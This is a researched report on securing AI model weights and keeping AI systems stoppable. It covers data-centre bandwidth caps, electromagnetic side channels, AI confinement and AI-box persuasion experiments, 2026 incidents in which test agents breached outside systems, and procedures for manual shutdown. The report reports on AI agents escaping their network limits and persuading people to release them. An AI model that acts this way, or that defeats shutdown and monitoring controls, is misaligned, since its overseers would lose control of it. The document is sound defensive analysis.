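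Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce how much data leaves. A company could keep data-heavy work inside the Weight Enclave, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. These methods suit a company that mostly uses its model for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues say that the draft's cap depends on a model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a company for which this isn't true needs other controls. A service that sends video to millions of people could easily be in that position.

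### Training spread over several sites

A cap that prevents theft also hinders training one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange data about as large as the model. In the usual method, many copies of the model process different parts of the training data. Each copy calculates how every weight should change, and the copies combine their results before the next step.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate that each data exchange in training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would be about 1.34 TB. They consider ten seconds a reasonable length for a training step, but over a connection capped at 1 megabit a second, the exchange after that step would take 124 days.

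Sites can exchange results less often by using a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for many steps before synchronising with the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this with a much smaller model on two machines that synchronised every 500 steps, and the traffic between them fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. That hundredfold reduction would not make training practical for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 under the same cap, because the sites would train for 83 minutes and then wait 124 days to exchange results.

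The SL5 draft mentions a speculative alternative in which sites exchange results once a day on encrypted drives. The data would fit on a single drive, but at ten seconds per step, each site would train for 8,640 steps between exchanges. That is 17 times as many as in the DiLoCo test, and the copies of the model drift further apart the longer they train separately. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training over several sites may be infeasible under their rules. They also ask whether any long-distance connection can be secured against the most capable states, since a secure one would remove the need for couriers.

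If neither approach works, the company has to train at one very large site. All the electricity for training then has to be delivered there, and a saboteur who reached the site could halt the whole project.

### Signals through walls and power lines

Working computers give off faint radio waves, and changes in their power use travel along the supply cables. During the Second World War, an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory. Bell engineers then recorded the machine's signals from a building across the street and recovered about three quarters of the secret text. The US government's rules for preventing such leaks are called TEMPEST.

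A formula called the Shannon–Hartley theorem limits how much information a leak can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the background noise strength. A shield reduces S, and a jammer increases N.

If a leaking signal is exactly as strong as the noise (S/N = 1) across a band one gigahertz wide, it could carry up to a billion bits a second. The shielded racks in the SL5 draft weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, which lowers the limit to about 0.14 bits a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take almost two million years to escape, but a 256-bit encryption key would take half an hour.

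Keys therefore need much better protection from leaks than weights do. Bandwidth caps don't provide it, since a connection so slow that copying a model over it would take years can still carry a key in a fraction of a second. IAPS warns that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its emissions to work out encryption keys. Independent researchers also find it hard to check the hardware's defenses because chip makers keep their designs secret.

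The SL5 draft requires radio shielding around the Red Zones. It also requires equipment that smooths the power supply, so that an eavesdropper on the power line learns less. Network cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run through hardened conduits or alarmed carriers even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas the rules for US government rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic.

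Someone could also hide a transmitter in the equipment. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys how signals might escape through air, walls, power lines and cooling water. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, and deals with treaties under which the data centre's owner is the one suspected of cheating. The proposed defence combines metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and surprise inspections to keep hidden signals down to a few thousand bits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, even a fairly small model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to transmit.

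MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers. But the estimate is based on three weeks of research, and it is for a design that allows leaks far too fast to protect keys. That design makes more sense for a treaty inspector, who wants to prevent secret large-scale computing, than for a company with a master key to hide.

### The sealed machine

Some researchers have proposed isolating a computer to contain the AI on it, as well as to keep thieves out. The underlying problem is older. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could use someone else's program without letting it pass on the customer's data. Even a program that couldn't send messages might signal to another by varying how heavily it used the machine. Lampson thought blocking every such channel could be expensive, and that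 a customer who could accept some leakage might do better to limit how fast data leaked.

The makers of an advanced AI might confine it because nobody can tell whether its goals are safe. They could keep it on an isolated machine and let it exchange only text with a few operators. They could still study it and use its advice, and if it turned out to be hostile, it could not act on the world directly.

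The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge rejected this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly. Each day for the captors would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with helpful advice that also led to freedom.

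A system that let no information out would avoid this danger, but it would also be useless because, as the philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010), people couldn't learn anything from it. Any useful AI therefore has a channel to at least one person, and that person can open doors, carry drives and connect cables.

In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether text alone could persuade someone to release an AI. He played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who were confident they would refuse. The first two agreed to let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes and won one. He never published the conversations, and the volunteers knew that no real AI would escape, so the results can't show how often a real guard would give in. But they are evidence against the claim that a determined person would always refuse.

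People have also sided with an AI system outside a game. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He published conversations with it and, by his account, invited a lawyer to his home to speak with it. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Lemoine acted on LaMDA's behalf even though it was much weaker than today's models and there is no sign that it had a plan.

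Defenders of confinement reply that a narrow channel is still safer than a wide one. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later proposed an oracle that can only choose from a list of answers written in advance. A choice among eight answers carries three bits of information, too little for a persuasive message. But the oracle could still do harm by choosing the wrong answer, such as the wrong medical treatment from a list of eight.

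This reply works only if the channel is narrow enough to prevent the particular harm. At 100 kilobits a second, a thief would need two and a half years to remove a terabyte, but the channel could still carry about 2,000 words of plain English every second. A cap meant to prevent theft of the weights therefore does almost nothing to stop a model from persuading people. An operator worried about persuasion has to restrict what the model can say and who reads it.

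### When AI agents reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR reviewed the incident and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its network access.

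The boundaries that failed were software and network settings, so better locks would have made no difference. Anthropic's tests, for example, were misconfigured. The agents didn't get past any doors, and the servers they ran on stayed in their racks.

An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, probably would have prevented this. Thiergart and colleagues say their draft includes no measures specific to misaligned AI, but it allows no external connections to the SL5 Network, the larger network around the Weight Enclaves. If the companies had run their tests on such a network, a mistake in the settings alone could not have given an agent a route to another organisation. Someone would also have had to connect a cable or a wireless device.

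The air gap would have changed much less inside the network. Agents could still have exchanged messages, attacked other machines and interfered with research. The SL5 Network can include offices and data centres in several cities, so agents might have many machines to attack. The draft also lets models run their own experiments on the network in confined environments, which may be virtual machines, in which case the boundary around an experiment would again be software.

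Some tests are hard to move behind an air gap. Testing how well an agent can hack or use the web there requires an imitation of the internet, which is expensive to build and may not be realistic. The SL5 Network also has no public-facing parts, so a company that sells access to its model must run a copy somewhere else. A customer's agent with an internet connection could then reach outside systems as easily as before.

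Isolated networks still need software updates and data, and someone has to bring them in. In 2008, an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious software to classified US networks, and the Pentagon temporarily banned such drives. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant with no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a removable drive.

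The SL5 draft therefore calls for all incoming data to be held in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing what the screening flags. The screening has to find ordinary malicious software as well as text or training data written to manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods cannot do this reliably against sophisticated attackers.

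## When locks keep the operators out

If harmful data gets past the screening, or a model turns out to be dangerous for some other reason, people have to stop the model, and some of them may need to get into the locked building fast. The security measures that delay intruders can also delay these people.

### Doors when the power fails

The designer of an electric lock has to decide what the lock does when it loses power or contact with its controller. A fail-secure lock stays locked, and a fail-safe lock opens. A magnetic lock is fail-safe, because its electromagnet holds the door only while current flows. An electric strike, a powered catch in the door frame, can work either way.

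Fail-safe locks open when they lose power, so a burglar could get into a data hall by cutting the power to its doors. Fail-secure locks stay locked, but they also shut out the engineer who comes to restore the power, unless she has a mechanical key.

US fire codes generally require that anyone inside can leave without a key, a tool or special knowledge. In 1911, 146 workers died in a fire at the Triangle garment factory in New York, where managers had locked an exit. A fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside in a power cut, but it can meet these fire codes if the inside handle pulls back the latch mechanically, so that anyone can leave even without power.

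Fire safety rules make it harder to stop a thief on the way out. The draft SL5 standard requires vestibules at exits, but they have to let people through in a fire. US codes allow some doors to open with a delay. When someone pushes the door, an alarm sounds, and the door opens 15 seconds later, or 30 if the local authority agrees. The door must unlock at once if the fire alarm goes off or the power fails, so a thief could set off the fire alarm to avoid the delay. Guards therefore need to watch the exits during an evacuation.

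Fire codes do much less for people who need to get in. Firefighters can break down a door or use a key from a locked box at the entrance. US defence rules for SCIFs let emergency crews enter without clearance, escorted when practical. Crew members who see classified material sign a statement afterwards.

A company's own staff also need a way to get in during an emergency, often called a break-glass procedure. One person can take an emergency key from a sealed, alarmed box without waiting for approval. Afterwards, a manager reviews the recordings and someone changes the locks.

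The record deters misuse but doesn't prevent it, and a thief who plans to leave the country may not care about the alarm. So the emergency key should open only the rooms needed for a shutdown, such as the electrical room, and not the cages holding the storage drives.

### Six hours at Facebook

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time, according to Communications of the ACM. It lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*.

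Facebook (2021) explained the causes the next day. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres, but the command disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have stopped it but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then withdrew from the internet automatically because they could no longer reach the data centres.

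Engineers could not repair the fault remotely because both their normal connection and the separate emergency one were down. Many of their diagnostic tools relied on DNS and had also failed. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but security measures slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even for someone standing next to it. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees also couldn't get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working.

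Restarting also required care, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised for this in "storm" drills, deliberately taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but had never simulated losing the whole backbone.

Facebook promised to look for ways to practise that too, and to strengthen its testing. It announced no change to its physical access controls, and argued that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. Its account doesn't break down the six hours, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time went on getting past those controls. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* raises the question of why remote access and incident-response tools shared the infrastructure that failed.

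Facebook's argument is reasonable for a social network, where a slow recovery mainly costs money and annoys users. It is weaker for an AI system that is attacking other computers, because the harm continues until someone gets in.

### Three days at a safe

The ceremony for the internet's root key relies on safes. In early 2020, the manufacturer was discontinuing their locks, so staff at the California site planned to replace them before the next ceremony, on 12 February. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), by one of the volunteers who hold keys to the deposit boxes, says the first replacement went smoothly. On 11 February, the old lock on the second safe failed when staff tried to open it one last time.

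*Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, by Kim Davies, who runs the IANA service, describes the fault. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. IANA postponed the ceremony and considered holding it at its duplicate site in Virginia.

A locksmith began drilling on Friday 14 February. The organisers expected the job to take a few hours, but it took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling triggered anti-burglary mechanisms in the lock. Davies (2020) announced at 22:10 UTC on Saturday that the safe was open, and scheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC, about three days late. Staff fitted a new lock.

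The delay did no harm because each ceremony prepares signatures well in advance. The organisers also needed three of the volunteers to stay in California, and exactly three could. With fewer, they would have had to reconvene later or change the plan for the next ceremony.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. InfoQ's *DNSSEC signing delay* (2020) describes an emergency plan in which local staff, possibly with a locksmith, would have forced open the deposit boxes. In the end, four volunteers transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them while they watched remotely. IANA changed its written rules to allow this, and the group signed enough material for nine months instead of three.

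This worked, but it weakened the ceremony's usual separation between ICANN and the outside volunteers. ICANN had weeks to discuss and publish the change. An operator who has to stop a model right away would need to have agreed on such exceptions beforehand.

### Stopping a model by hand

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government seals a defence computer inside a mountain with its own power supply, and its makers can't reach it when it begins to give them orders. Real data centres have several controls that people can reach. The times below are rough estimates for a hypothetical site with staff on duty, measured from the decision to stop the model.

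| Control | Who uses it | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, the software that assigns work to accelerators | A cluster engineer, remotely | Seconds to a few minutes | Useless if the network is down or an attacker controls the scheduler |
| Network link | A network engineer remotely, or a technician who unplugs the cables | Seconds remotely, 10 to 30 minutes in person | The model keeps running inside the building |
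| Circuit breakers | An electrician or facilities engineer on site | 10 to 30 minutes | Backup power takes over if someone opens the wrong breaker |
| Cooling | A facilities engineer | 10 to 30 minutes, plus a few for the chips to overheat | May damage hardware |

An engineer who shuts down servers at the breakers needs to know which ones to open. If grid power fails, batteries keep the servers running until diesel generators start, so the servers could run for hours or days after she disconnects the building from the grid. To stop them sooner, she has to cut the supply between the batteries and the racks. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button near the exit that does this. Servers may also restart on their own when the power returns, so operators should configure them to stay off.

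Cutting the cooling can shut down dense racks quickly. If the accelerators in a rack give off 86 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 50 litres of water, the water warms by about 0.4°C a second once the outside cooling stops, or 30°C in just over a minute. Accelerators normally slow down and then switch off before they are damaged. Still, switching off the power is better if anyone can reach a breaker.

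Getting to the controls can take longer than using them. Suppose an engineer at home finds at 2:00 a.m. that her stop command doesn't work. She spends ten minutes phoning the site and explaining the problem. The technician there isn't allowed into the electrical room alone, and the second authorised person lives 20 minutes away. Once that person arrives, they need another five minutes to get through the vestibule and find the breaker. By 2:35, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could have sent out more than 2.5 terabytes, enough for a complete copy of a large model.

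The company could avoid most of this delay by letting one person stop the model but requiring two to restart it. An insider who abused the power to stop the model would do limited, recoverable damage, and the log would record who did it. In the earlier example of a cluster with $4 billion of hardware, the company would lose about $91,000 in value from an hour's interruption, plus the work since the last checkpoint.

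A model is harder to stop when it runs at several sites, because it keeps running until the last copy stops. If each site has a 95% chance of stopping its copy within ten minutes, independently of the others, ten sites have only a 60% chance of all succeeding in that time. Many services also restart work elsewhere when a site fails, so an operator who cuts the power in one building may just move the model to another. She has to turn off this failover first.

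A single command that stops every site would be much faster, but an attacker who obtained it could stop them all too. The company could send the command over a separate network and still train staff at each site to act by hand. Neither method reaches a stolen copy or one on a customer's premises.

### Keeping the controls separate

When Facebook's network failed, the badge system and the tools for repairing the network failed too. A company can keep its doors working during a network failure by storing the list of authorised people in each door's controller, with a battery and a mechanical key as backups. But if a controller loses its connection just before the company dismisses someone, its list will be out of date and that person's badge will still open the door. Staff also need phones and contact lists that don't rely on the company's network.

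Operators of AI systems have another reason to separate these controls. In 2026, AI agents reached systems they weren't supposed to. An agent that reached the software for doors, power and cooling could lock people out, switch the servers back on, or falsify the display that shows whether the servers are off. Operators should therefore be able to cut the power with a switch wired directly to the breaker, and confirm the result on a meter that doesn't report through the model's network.

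This separation conflicts with using AI to run buildings. In 2018, Google said it had let an AI system directly control the cooling at several of its data centres, and that human operators could take over at any time. That system was far more limited than today's agents. If a company gives a modern model such a role, the manual override has to work without depending on the model.

An inexpensive drill can test most of this. Staff disconnect a building's network, then see whether they can still get in, find the right breaker and switch off a test rack. The drill should take place at night with whoever is on duty, because the person who designed the procedure may be the only one who can follow it from memory.

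### Attacks that bypass the doors

Locks also don't protect against an attacker who destroys the building from outside. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another site in Bahrain by striking nearby. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery.

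Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* quotes an Amazon status update that listed structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking and payments. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* reports that Amazon needed permission to turn the power back on after the fire, which shows that an operator can lose control of its own breakers in an emergency.

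In September, Russia began a series of strikes on data centres in Kyiv. One on 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the company Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after a strike on 25 September. A strike the next day forced Cosmonova to shut down its data centre, which took several television channels off the air.

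Two weeks later, drones hit data centres that train AI models. Yandex, one of Russia's largest technology companies, had two of its three supercomputers at a data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian drone attack started a fire there on 8 October and that the site stopped operating completely. Nobody was hurt. The data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies defence companies, so it isn't clear which of the two Ukraine meant to hit.

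The connectivity of Yandex's network fell to around 70% of normal, according to measurements cited in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex moved work to its other sites, but a strike on 9 October disabled several modules of its data centre in Kaluga, and another on 11 October shut down the one in Vladimir, which housed the third supercomputer.

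By 12 October, Yandex's search, maps, mail and other services were gradually returning, though some functions were still unavailable, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). In early December, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that Yandex had restored 99.99% of access to files on Disk, its file storage service. Yandex told Meduza that it could not recover 2.84% of the customer data in its cloud because equipment was badly damaged and those customers had no backups there (*Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

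Accounts of the supercomputers' condition differ. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* relays a claim by the science outlet T-invariant that the cooling system, which used outside air, drew soot into the servers and caused short circuits. Yandex said on 26 October that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, and no independent inspection has settled the question. Even by its own account, the machines at Sasovo were still offline 18 days after the strike.

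An attacker may be able to cut a data centre's power without attacking the building. In 2013, gunmen cut communication cables near the Metcalf electrical substation in California and then shot at its transformers, damaging 17 of them. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took 27 days. A data centre that relied solely on such a substation for grid power would have needed enough diesel to run its generators for nearly four weeks.

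Thicker roofs, nets and underground halls can reduce the damage from drones. But a private company can't normally run its own air defences, and the power lines and cooling equipment of a large AI site make it hard to hide.

### One site or many

Keeping a model in one building makes it easier to guard and to stop. If thieves have a 2% chance of succeeding at any given site each year, a company with ten sites faces an annual risk of about 18%, because thieves need to succeed at only one. Every extra site also needs its own guards, custodians and shutdown drills.

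Dispersal helps the system survive. If an enemy has an independent 10% chance of destroying each of three sites, it has a one in a thousand chance of destroying all three. But attacks in a war are not independent. Three of Yandex's five data centres came under attack within four days. According to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, a source told The Bell that the company could manage without one site, would have serious problems without two and might lose core services without three.

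Sites in different countries are less likely to fail together. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* reports that a Russian strike destroyed the Kyiv data centre used by the hosting company MiroHost, but 90 to 95% of its customers had their services abroad and noticed nothing. Many Ukrainian providers could not afford duplicate sites, however. An AI company with a foreign site must also trust another government with its model weights.

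Some strategists see an advantage in keeping AI sites vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would hold back from a dangerous race for superior AI if each knew the others could sabotage its projects. They recommended building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A concentrated site suits this strategy. But a government that misjudges what a rival is training could start a war over an ordinary data centre, and Sasovo shows how hard it can be to tell what an attacker was targeting.

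A company could avoid part of the conflict by running its most dangerous model at only one or two sites, where staff can stop it, and keeping encrypted backups of the weights in distant vaults. A backup on a drive takes little space and can't attack anyone or restart itself. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

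Backups preserve the model but not the accelerators, so the company might still have to wait months for new hardware. They also give thieves more places to steal the model from. Davies considers the same problem for the root key. More sites would make ceremonies easier to hold but would give ICANN more locations to defend. He adds that if ICANN rotated among more sites, each would sit unused for longer, and an intruder would have more time to work unnoticed. An intruder could also go unnoticed in a backup vault that nobody opens for years, so the company would need to inspect it regularly and test that the backup still works.
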